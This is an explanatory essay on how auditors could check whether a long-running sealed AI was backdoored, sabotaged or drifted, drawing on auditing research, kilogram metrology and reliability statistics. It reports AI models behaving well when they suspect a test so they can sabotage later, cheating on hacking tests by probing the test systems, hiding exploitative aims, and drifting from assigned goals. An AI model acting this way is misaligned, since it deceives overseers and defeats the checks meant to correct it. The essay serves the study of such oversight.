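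### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Auditors who can't find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, starting again from zero at *n*, but gets some sums wrong. Say *n* is 100 and the user wants 31 + 46. The user picks a random number, such as 58, and asks the program for 31 + 58 and 46 − 58. The results are 89 and 88 (−12 is the same as 88 modulo 100), and the program adds them to get 177, or 77, which is correct. Corrupting the answer to 31 + 46 doesn't help an attacker, because the user never asks for that sum. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

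The paper extends the idea to machine learning. Its proofs assume nothing about the suspect model's honesty, but they only cover cases where the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function. Nobody knows, for example, how to break a question about rationing water into random questions whose answers combine into the correct answer. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real-world models.

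Even a perfect method of this kind would make the AI safer to consult in the future but would not help confirm its claim. The method is meant to produce essentially the same cleaned-up answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so auditors couldn't use those answers to determine whether the AI had been compromised during the past three hundred years.

### How often auditors find what is there

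Proofs about undetectable backdoors describe what a very skilled attacker could do. Most hidden behaviours are probably cruder. Researchers have planted some in AI systems and measured how often auditors find them.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors that automated judges might make when scoring answers in training, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the judges really made these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the judges. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

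Four teams who knew nothing about the aim investigated the model, and three of them found it. One technique was to start the model's answer with words such as "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", which sometimes led the model to mention the judges. But the breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and note that a real model's training data may not contain documents that explain what is wrong with it. The sealed AI's auditors may have no training data unless the founders kept it.

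*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a much larger scale. The researchers gave language models 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it produced 56 models. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then submitting ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs on every model with each set of tools.

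The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. The investigator did no better than with chat when it had to write such openings itself.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the easiest group of models, but hardly helped with models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. The success rate was only 22.3% with a tool that adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise,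 or didn't work out what the evidence meant. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so these figures don't rule out useful information in the weights.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose the auditors think there is a 10% chance that the sealed AI has hidden behaviour, then search for it and find none. How far their suspicion should fall depends on how likely the search was to find hidden behaviour if it existed. The table assumes the search never reports hidden behaviour that isn't there.

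| Search | Chance of finding a hidden behaviour | Chance of compromise after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best AuditBench tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best AuditBench tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Any efficient questioning, signature backdoor | almost 0% | 10% |

The assumption about false accusations is generous. The AuditBench investigator always submits ten guesses, so at least nine are usually wrong, and the researchers can tell which because they planted the behaviour. The sealed AI's auditors would have no known answer to check their ten suspicions against, so they would have to test each one and be able to dismiss the false ones.

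Repeating a search helps less than it might seem, because a tool tends to miss the same behaviours each time. If each run had an independent 58% chance of exposing each model, five runs would miss only 1.3% of hidden behaviours. If the tool always exposed the same 58% of models, five runs would still miss 42%. AuditBench's results fall between these cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one behaviour, a concern with animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, deferring to users even when they were wrong, in only 17. With a different tool, which ran long simulated conversations, it identified the concern with animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Auditors with a limited budget should therefore vary their methods before repeating any.

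### Sabotage and the AI that notices the test

Comparisons with the founders' weights will not expose an AI that has been falsifying the maintenance records since its first week. Its answers will match when the auditors replay them on the founders' model, because that model would have falsified the records too. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar limit to their method, which protects against tampered machinery but not against a model that leaks its own weights as intended behaviour. To find this kind of sabotage, the auditors have to test how the AI behaves or examine the work it has done.

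A test is informative only if the AI behaves in it as it does at work. Treutlein and colleagues, who trained the overt saboteurs described earlier, recorded one of them reasoning as a simulated employee pressed it to release another AI system without permission. The model considered whether the request was real or a test, noted that refusing in a test might build trust and win it more freedom for actual sabotage later, and refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

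Suppose a saboteur spoils 5% of its real tasks, and auditors notice every act of sabotage in their tests. If the AI can't recognise tests, it has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 of them. But an AI that has answered questions from ten generations of custodians has had plenty of practice at telling tests from real tasks. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, its chance of passing all 100 rises to about 61%. Auditors who started with a 10% estimate that the AI was a saboteur could then lower it only to 6.3% after a clean result, instead of to less than 0.1%.

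The auditors could get around this by building tests from real work. Treutlein and colleagues partly did this by having the models redo single steps from real records of Anthropic employees' tasks. The auditors could take a genuine request from the log and change one detail so that they know the right answer. They would also need to read the results closely. In Treutlein's experiment, the automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per run and, on its own, identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages and the overall summary didn't show it. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

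An AI can also pass a test by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for this in its hacking tests, which ask a model to find a hidden string of characters while staying within a defined area and following certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time without being told to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

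In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The sealed AI's auditors should guard against similar attempts, because if the machine that computes the hash or marks the tests is on a network the AI can reach, the AI may be able to change the result.

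AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules. But the models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. AISI therefore relies on a monitoring model and on people who read the transcripts, and it treats its counts as lower bounds. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but it would not know about cheating that nobody caught.

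The AI's past work avoids some of these problems, since it did most of that work when nobody was testing it. But the work is hard to judge. The auditors can count the seeds in the reserve and compare the total with the AI's inventory, but they can't go back and measure the temperature in year 40. Any errors they find could be sabotage or honest mistakes. When Treutlein and colleagues had a model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it also found some in the work of harmless models.

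The direction of the errors in the maintenance records may reveal more than their number. Honest mistakes should make some parts look more worn than they were and others less worn. The auditors could reasonably suspect sabotage if nearly all the errors they can check had led the custodians to open the machine sooner than necessary. This check would miss a more careful saboteur who falsified only the readings that nobody could check later.

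## Drift: change that nobody made

Drift is change that nobody intended, and it can be hard to tell apart from tampering. If custodians complain for forty years that the water rations are too small, and the AI's notes on these complaints slowly make it more generous, the AI has drifted. If one custodian had typed the same complaints to make the AI more generous, without authority to do so, it would be tampering, but the log might look identical.

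Legitimate learning also changes behaviour. If the founders told the AI to revise its rainfall estimates every year from a gauge on the roof, the new estimates are what they asked for, but it is drift if the revisions also make the AI less and less willing to admit uncertainty.

An AI's advice can become harmful because the world has changed, even if the AI hasn't. An AI that recommends 20 litres of water per person a day in year 1 and again in year 300 has not drifted, even if the district's population has tripled and the advice would now empty the reservoir.

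### Which designs can drift

The simplest design has frozen weights and no memory between conversations. Each conversation starts from the same state, so nothing anyone said in year 90 can affect an answer in year 91. The AI can still shift within a conversation, because everything said so far is part of its input, but the shift ends when the conversation does. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found the largest shifts in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slight ones in coding and writing.

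A computer that runs for three hundred years will need new parts. The founders' hash would detect a failing disk that altered the stored weights, but not a worn processor that made arithmetic errors and left the file unchanged. New processors may round differently from the old ones, and the custodians will eventually have to rewrite the software for new hardware. Each of these repairs may be authorised and may still change a few answers that nobody thinks to compare, and those changes add up to drift even if the weights stay the same.

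An AI with frozen weights and a growing memory can drift much further. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that this needs no retraining, because the system's earlier outputs become later inputs. A common cause is repeated summarising, in which a system that can't keep all its notes condenses them, and later condenses the summaries. "Keep rations small in dry years" might become "keep rations small". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift. It distinguishes it from procedural drift, in which a clumsy workaround becomes a habit, and from goal drift, in which biases in the memory pull the system away from its instructions.

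Change through memory can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models with and without a store of past successes and failures. None of them behaved unsafely in the test without the store, but some did with it, and particular incidents in the stored experience could trigger the change. A week of such incidents could therefore affect the sealed AI more than the century before it.

The third design keeps learning, so its weights change too. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes tests in which models adapted their strategies through interaction. Models that were well behaved at first moved towards breaking the rules when doing so repeatedly brought better results. This design is the hardest for auditors to check, because authorised learning and drift both change the weights.

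### How far present systems drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio and was instructed to pursue one goal, such as maximising profits. It also received emails and news articles containing arguments for another goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

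The drift score was the drop in the fraction of the budget spent on stocks that fit the goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

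In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens of text. Its only lapse, in the most difficult conditions, was a slight failure to sell shares left over from the profit-seeking phase. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. Auditors of the sealed AI should therefore look for things it has stopped doing, which are easy to miss in a log of what it did.

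At the end, Arike and colleagues also asked the models what their goal was, and the ones that had drifted most tended to state the wrong goal. This could help the auditors, because an AI that cannot notice its own change might still describe its present goal accurately, and the auditors could compare that description with what the founders wrote down.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a hypothesis from earlier work that drift occurs because an instruction has less influence as more text follows it. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's own past messages with random text, drift increased with the number of these messages. They suspect that models imitate the pattern of behaviour in their own history, but call the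 evidence only suggestive.

A later experiment fits that suspicion. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same trading task, and all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in a model's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although a version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The sealed AI works from its own very long history, so if custodians notice drift and correct its instructions, it may still keep pursuing the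 goal it drifted to.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied longer, real tasks in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 sessions, mostly programming, in which people had used AI agents. They copied the state of a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation but pick Python after a long session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

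In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely they kept to the usual assistant's manner. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. When the software condensed a session's history to save space, the score changed by an average of only 0.03 points. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so newer models aren't uniformly steadier. These results concern manner, and a model that now says it likes Python may have exactly the same goals as before.

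All of these tests are far shorter than the centuries the AI claims. The trading simulations run a little over 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the programming sessions last hours, while three centuries is about 2.6 million hours. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and others in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but warns that this figure is a rough estimate. At ten answers a day, the sealed AI would reach 1,000 interactions in its first hundred days.

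How far the AI drifts in the remaining 299 years or so depends on the pattern of the drift. If it continues steadily in one direction, the AI ends up about 1,100 times as far from its starting point as it was after 1,000 answers. If each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the AI ends up about 33 times as far away. If the shift comes early and then levels off, as it did in the programming sessions, the AI hardly moves any further. Nobody has run a test long enough to show which of these patterns would hold for centuries.

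### The kilogram and its copies

Auditors can measure drift only against a standard that hasn't drifted. The people responsible for the kilogram had this problem for more than a century.

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it in a vault outside Paris with six official copies. Opening the vault took three keys, each held by a different office-holder (Davis, 2003, *The SI unit of mass*). In the 1920s, BIPM predicted in one of its histories that the definition would stay stable to 10 parts in a billion for 10,000 years.

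By the comparison of 1988 to 1992, most of the official copies had become about 50 micrograms heavier relative to the prototype, or 50 parts in a billion. (For the original set of national prototypes, which had gone out to member countries, BIPM's *Historical perspective* gives a median difference of about 25 micrograms.) Comparison alone could not show which objects had changed. If the prototype's mass has changed by *a* since 1889 and a copy's by *b*, a balance measures only

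*b* − *a* = 50 micrograms

The copy may have gained 50 micrograms, or the prototype may have lost 50. According to *Kilogram*, from the US national measurement institute NIST, a combination of the two is more likely. Davis adds that the whole set might have been drifting together. If every object had gained another 1,000 micrograms, the balance would have given the same reading.

The prototype was also a copy of an earlier standard, the Kilogramme des Archives, a platinum cylinder from the 1790s. Its makers matched it to that cylinder in the 1880s. In 1939, BIPM found that the older cylinder had lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years, and nobody knows how much it had lost before the prototype was matched to it.

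The sealed AI's auditors have something the metrologists lacked, a file of weights that can stay exactly the same for three centuries. But to compare behaviour they also need questions and people to mark the answers, and the markers' standards change over time. Suppose the founders' test asks whether the AI addresses the custodians respectfully. An answer full of formal titles gets top marks in year 1 but a lower mark in year 300, when people find it servile. Auditors could mistake the lower mark for drift in the AI, when only the markers' standards have changed.

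The opposite error is harder to catch. An AI that reads the custodians' messages every day may pick up new manners and values at the same rate as they do. Its *b* − *a* would then stay near zero, and it would get top marks every year while moving steadily away from the system the founders sealed.

Even markers from the same year can give different measures of drift. Ding and colleagues used other AI models as judges, and the scores from their main judge showed an average shift of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions. When they tried judges from five model families, the averages differed even in direction, although certain models shifted more than certain others under every judge. The researchers therefore also used measures that need no judge, such as whether an answer followed a required format. The founders could likewise choose tests that a simple program can mark, but these would provide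 little evidence of whether the AI's advice is still fair.

Metrologists eventually solved their problem by giving up the cylinder. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, a constant of nature that laboratories can use to determine a mass independently. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* describes a comparison of results from ten institutes and lowers mass values that trace back to the old prototype by 12 micrograms from 1 March 2026, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. The new definition still can't reveal what the prototype weighed in 1889, because nobody measured it against the Planck constant at the time. An AI's judgment, such as its answer to a question about rationing water, has no comparable constant to be checked against.

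### Passing three hundred checks

Suppose the custodians examine the AI once a year and approve it if some measure of its behaviour has grown by no more than 1% since the last check. The measure might be how often it recommends opening the machine for repairs. If it grows by exactly 1% each year, the AI passes every time, but after *n* checks the measure is 1.01ⁿ times its original value:

| Check | Change since the previous check | Size relative to the original |
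|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.10 |
| 70 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1% | 7.3 |
| 300 | 1% | 19.8 |

The custodians have been careful, and all three hundred of their certificates are accurate, but each covers only one year. If they had compared the AI with a sealed original and allowed a total change of 10%, the AI would have failed the tenth check.

This is the worst case the rule allows, because every change goes in the same direction. If the measure rose or fell by 1% at random each year, it would typically end within about 17% of where it began. But the sealed AI could plausibly drift in one direction, because it may imitate its own past answers and each generation of custodians may reward the same flattering habits.

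To keep the total change within 10% over 300 checks, the custodians would have to tighten the yearly limit to about 0.03%. That is a third of one question on a thousand-question test, so no such test could enforce the limit.

BIPM had a similar problem. Weighing the prototype risked wearing it down, so after 1992 the staff left it in the vault and maintained the kilogram with working standards, which they compared with each other. When they took the prototype out again in 2014, they found that all the working standards had become lighter relative to it, by between 18 and 88 micrograms, and that the kilogram as BIPM maintained it was off by 35 micrograms (Stock 2015, *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*). The staff had noticed some standards drifting relative to others, but without the prototype they couldn't detect the drift that all of them shared. The standards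 they had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested wear.

The six official copies, which had mostly stayed in the vault, had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the prototype. The 2014 results did not confirm the trend that had produced the earlier gap of 50 micrograms. A forecast based on that trend would have been wrong, as was the forecast of 10,000 years' stability.

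A sealed original of the AI would not wear out, since people can copy a file as often as they like. The founders could store the weights, the starting contents of the memory and a set of recorded answers. *SPASM* (2026) uses this kind of comparison on simulated characters in conversations. The researchers ask a character a few questions before the conversation starts and repeat them as it goes on. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at time *t* is

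Drift(*t*) = distance between emb(answer at *t*) and emb(answer at the start)

The second term never changes, so small steps can't add up unnoticed. The embedding model has to stay the same too, or the auditors won't be able to tell whether the AI has changed or the embedding model has.

An original protects against the trap only as long as the custodians keep comparing the AI with it. Suppose that in year 80 they find a difference, decide it is harmless, and adopt the AI as it then stands as the new baseline, to avoid arguing about the difference every spring. If their successors do the same in years 160 and 240, the comparison is successive again. It has four links instead of three hundred, and each link may allow a much larger change.

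### What the original can't settle

Suppose the log from year 1 shows the AI recommending 20 litres of water per person a day in a drought, and today it recommends 15. The AI may have decayed, for example because an error in its notes from year 60 got into every later summary. It may have improved, having learned over thirty droughts that 20 litres empties the reservoir by August. Or the question may have changed, perhaps because "drought" meant one dry summer in year 1 and means three in a row today.

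The auditors can test the last explanation by asking the founders' copy today's question in exactly the same words. If the copy also answers 15 litres, the AI has probably not changed, at least on this subject. If it answers 20, the cause is either something the AI has acquired since it was sealed or the machine that runs it.

If the weights are frozen and the custodians kept dated copies of the AI's memory, the auditors can narrow this down further. They load the memory from year 150 into the founders' copy and ask again. If the answer is still 20, the change came later, and if it is 15, the change came earlier. As long as the answer changed only once, halving the range each time identifies the year in about nine tries.

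Suppose the search finds a note from year 140 in which the AI concluded that 20 litres was too much. The auditors must then decide whether the AI had learned something or made a mistake. Old reservoir levels might show whether its arithmetic was right. But the choice of a 15-litre ration also depends on how much hardship people should accept now to avoid a worse shortage later, and the founders may have judged that differently from people today. If the founders left written rules about what the AI could revise, the auditors can apply those. Otherwise they have to use their own values, which may also have changed over the three hundred years.

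The founders' copy is least useful on subjects that didn't exist when they made it. If a crop disease first appeared in year 210, the copy has no information about it, and its answer will differ from the present AI's whether or not the AI has drifted. Giving the copy a description of the disease would help, but the most likely source for that description is the AI's own notes.

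## What centuries without a detected breach show

Even if the founders left nothing to compare the AI with, the custodians might argue from its history that people have watched the building for three hundred years without finding a breach, so breaches must be very rare and the AI is almost certainly uncompromised. People reason this way about old bridges and long-established medicines, often with good results.

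The argument assumes that the custodians would have noticed a breach, that each year without a detected breach adds new evidence, and that the risk has stayed about the same. The clean record provides the most evidence if all three assumptions are true.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a breach in any one year. If the years are independent and the custodians notice every breach, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance:

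(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and researchers use it to limit the risk of a side effect that nobody in a drug trial had. For 300 clean years, the limit is 1% a year. If the annual risk were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the risk is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditors believed beforehand.

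Even a small annual risk of a breach adds up over three centuries. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of at least one breach in 300 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 95% when *p* is 1% and 26% when *p* is 0.1%. To keep that chance below 5%, the annual risk would have to be under 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,800. Establishing that with the rule of three would take about 17,500 years without a breach.

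The annual risk matters for judging the past because custodians can miss breaches. If they noticed every breach and had noticed none, none would have occurred, and the auditors would need the rule only to forecast the future.

### Dividing by the chance of noticing

When researchers read that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries. If 99% of residents reply that they had none, burglary is at least rare, provided they are telling the truth. That conclusion is much less certain if only 10% reply.

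Suppose the custodians notice one breach in five. Their record then puts an upper limit of 1% a year on the rate of breaches they notice, so the limit for all breaches is five times as high, or 5% a year. At that rate, about fifteen breaches would occur in three centuries, and the custodians would miss about twelve.

| Annual risk of a breach | Chance of at least one breach in 300 years | Chance that the custodians notice none |
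|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 55% |
| 5% | almost 100% | 5% |

The AI's claim is probably true if the annual risk of compromise is 0.1%, but almost certainly false if it is 1%. A record with no detected breach is only 1.7 times as likely at the lower risk, so it hardly helps the auditors decide between the two.

The one-in-five figure is also an assumption, and custodians may overestimate their vigilance. They can see signs of a breach without recognising them, as OpenAI's staff did with the messages between its agents in 2026.

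### When a breach silences the alarms

The rule of three treats each year as an independent trial, but a successful intruder may disable the alarms, in which case the later years without a detected breach are a result of the intrusion.

In a simple model, the building is either intact or compromised. An intact building has a 0.1% chance of becoming compromised each year, and the custodians have a 20% chance of noticing when that happens. If they miss it, the building stays compromised permanently.

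If the alarms keep working, the custodians get another 20% chance every year, so a breach has only about a 1% chance of escaping notice for twenty years. If the intruder silences the alarms, the custodians never get a second chance. Write *s* for the chance that the building is still intact after *n* years, which is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, and *d* for the chance of noticing the breach as it happens. Then

P(compromised | clean record) = (1 − d)(1 − s) / [s + (1 − d)(1 − s)]

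After 300 years, *s* is about 0.74, which gives

(0.8 × 0.26) / (0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 0.208 / 0.948 ≈ 0.22

| Length of clean record | Chance of compromise if the alarms keep working | Chance of compromise if the intruder silences them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 years | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| 300 years | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 years | 0.4% | 58% |

The custodians' argument is good if the alarms work, because almost any old breach would have come to light by now. But if the alarms have been silenced, suspicion should grow as the clean record gets longer, because each year adds another opportunity for a breach and does nothing to expose earlier ones. An intruder may also suppress false alarms to avoid attention, and a compromised building would then have a cleaner record than an intact one.

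Engineers have found a similar effect in software testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a target used in assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The target is for a protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Assessors usually assume that test results are independent. But if the results are so strongly correlated that a system passes either every test or none, one that just misses the target has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

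Salako and Zhao then considered assessors who think the tests are probably independent but allow a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. They calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with these beliefs. As the system passed more tests, this confidence rose, peaked, and then fell towards zero. A very long run of passes starts to look as if the tests are too easy, or as if whatever marks the results is missing the failures. This is a worst case, so assessors needn't expect a system with a perfect record to be unreliable, but they can't rule that out by running more of the same tests.

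### Quiet early centuries

Salako and Zhao's model also assumes that conditions stay the same, which is unlikely over any three centuries. Suppose nobody outside had instruments that could read the building's vibrations until year 270. The first 270 years then provide no evidence about that risk. The relevant record is only thirty years long, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% a year, or about 50% if the custodians notice one breach in five.

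The risk of a breach could also change gradually. If attackers' improving tools double the annual risk every 25 years, about half of all the risk since the founding falls in the last 25 years. But the custodians' tools improve too, so the risk may have fallen instead, and the lack of detected breaches is consistent with either trend.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe forecasts of software reliability as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which works only if the future resembles the period observed. They point out that even a repair can break this condition, because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. If the custodians replaced the alarm system in year 280, then by year 300 they have only twenty years of experience with the new one.

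Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A weakness triggered that rarely would have about a 6% chance of coming to light by accident in 300 years. But an attacker who discovers it in year 299 can deliberately exploit it the same day, and the custodians would have had no warning from the years before.

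### Another three hundred years

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They asked how much anyone can infer from a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of running for a further time *t* without one is

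R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed about the rate beforehand. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs, this becomes

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a failure-free period gives about even odds of another one equally long. After three hundred years without a detected breach, the custodians could be 99.7% confident that they won't detect one in the next year, but only 75% confident for the next hundred years and 50% for the next three hundred. An aircraft maker would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

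An observer can justify more confidence than the record alone supports only by having been confident before the record began. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. That person has to be almost certain of the conclusion before the test starts.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found their basic message still valid, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends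 on the system and the other evidence available.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, provides a partial answer. Assessors rarely have enough evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. With this method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

This caution can greatly increase the number of failure-free runs needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a system will work the next 46 times it has to act. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs to see it work 4,602 times without a failure. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who commits to only part of that belief and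 assumes the worst case for the rest needs 46,861.

But the method also lets assessors give credit for evidence that a system may have no faults at all, which the assumption of ignorance leaves out. Suppose the auditors have independent grounds for a belief θ that the building can't be breached. Let *u* be the chance that a building that *can* be breached would stay clean for 300 years. After 300 clean years, the chance of 300 more is

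[θ + (1 − θ)u²] / [θ + (1 − θ)u]

The auditors don't know *u*, so they use the value that gives the lowest chance of another 300 clean years. If θ is 50%, that value is about 0.41, and the chance is at least 83%. If θ is 90%, the chance is at least 97%.

θ has to come from somewhere other than the clean record, which can strengthen a belief that breaches are impossible but can't supply it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao apply the idea to a reactor protection system so simple that an assessor is 70% sure it has no faults. That much confidence seems reasonable for small software that engineers can check line by line, and it might be reasonable for the gate that releases one of sixteen fixed answers a day. It is hardly reasonable for a building with a maintenance door and ten generations of staff.

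Even for the reactor system, passing more tests helps only up to a point. As the number of passes grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence in meeting the target approaches

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

where *b* is the target failure probability and φ is the chance the assessor gives to positively correlated results. If θ is 70% and φ is 5%, the confidence levels off at about 93%. The remaining 7% is the possibility that the system is faulty and the results are perfectly correlated. Salako and Zhao conclude that the assessor needs some other kind of evidence to tell this apart from a faultless system.

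The auditors could also use a clean record to support a more limited claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal for self-driving cars in which the developer starts with a limited deployment, extends it as safe experience accumulates, and makes claims only about a limited period ahead. The auditors could likewise let the AI advise one village on its water for ten years before letting it advise the whole district. This would limit the damage if they were wrong about the AI, but they would still have to notice any harm its advice caused.

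### Two compromises that nobody noticed for years

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company and had it sell machines with weakened encryption so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in about 1993 and the CIA in about 2018. The full story became public in 2020, after the CIA's internal history of the operation leaked.

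A government that bought a weakened cipher machine in 1970 could have used it for thirty years without noticing a breach. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 10% on the yearly chance of a breach, even though the machine had been compromised since it arrived. It encrypted and decrypted messages as specified in its manual, so ordinary use gave no sign of the problem. A baseline made on delivery would have contained the same weakness.

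The other case is a listening device in Moscow. In August 1945, a delegation from a Soviet youth organisation gave the American ambassador a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in the study of his residence for about seven years. The device inside had no battery or active electronics and transmitted only when someone outside aimed a radio beam of the right frequency at it. Anyone searching the room for radio signals while the beam was off would have missed it, however often they searched.

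The embassy's precautions didn't reveal the device. A British radio operator happened to hear American conversations on an open Soviet air force channel, and American specialists eventually traced the signal to the carving.

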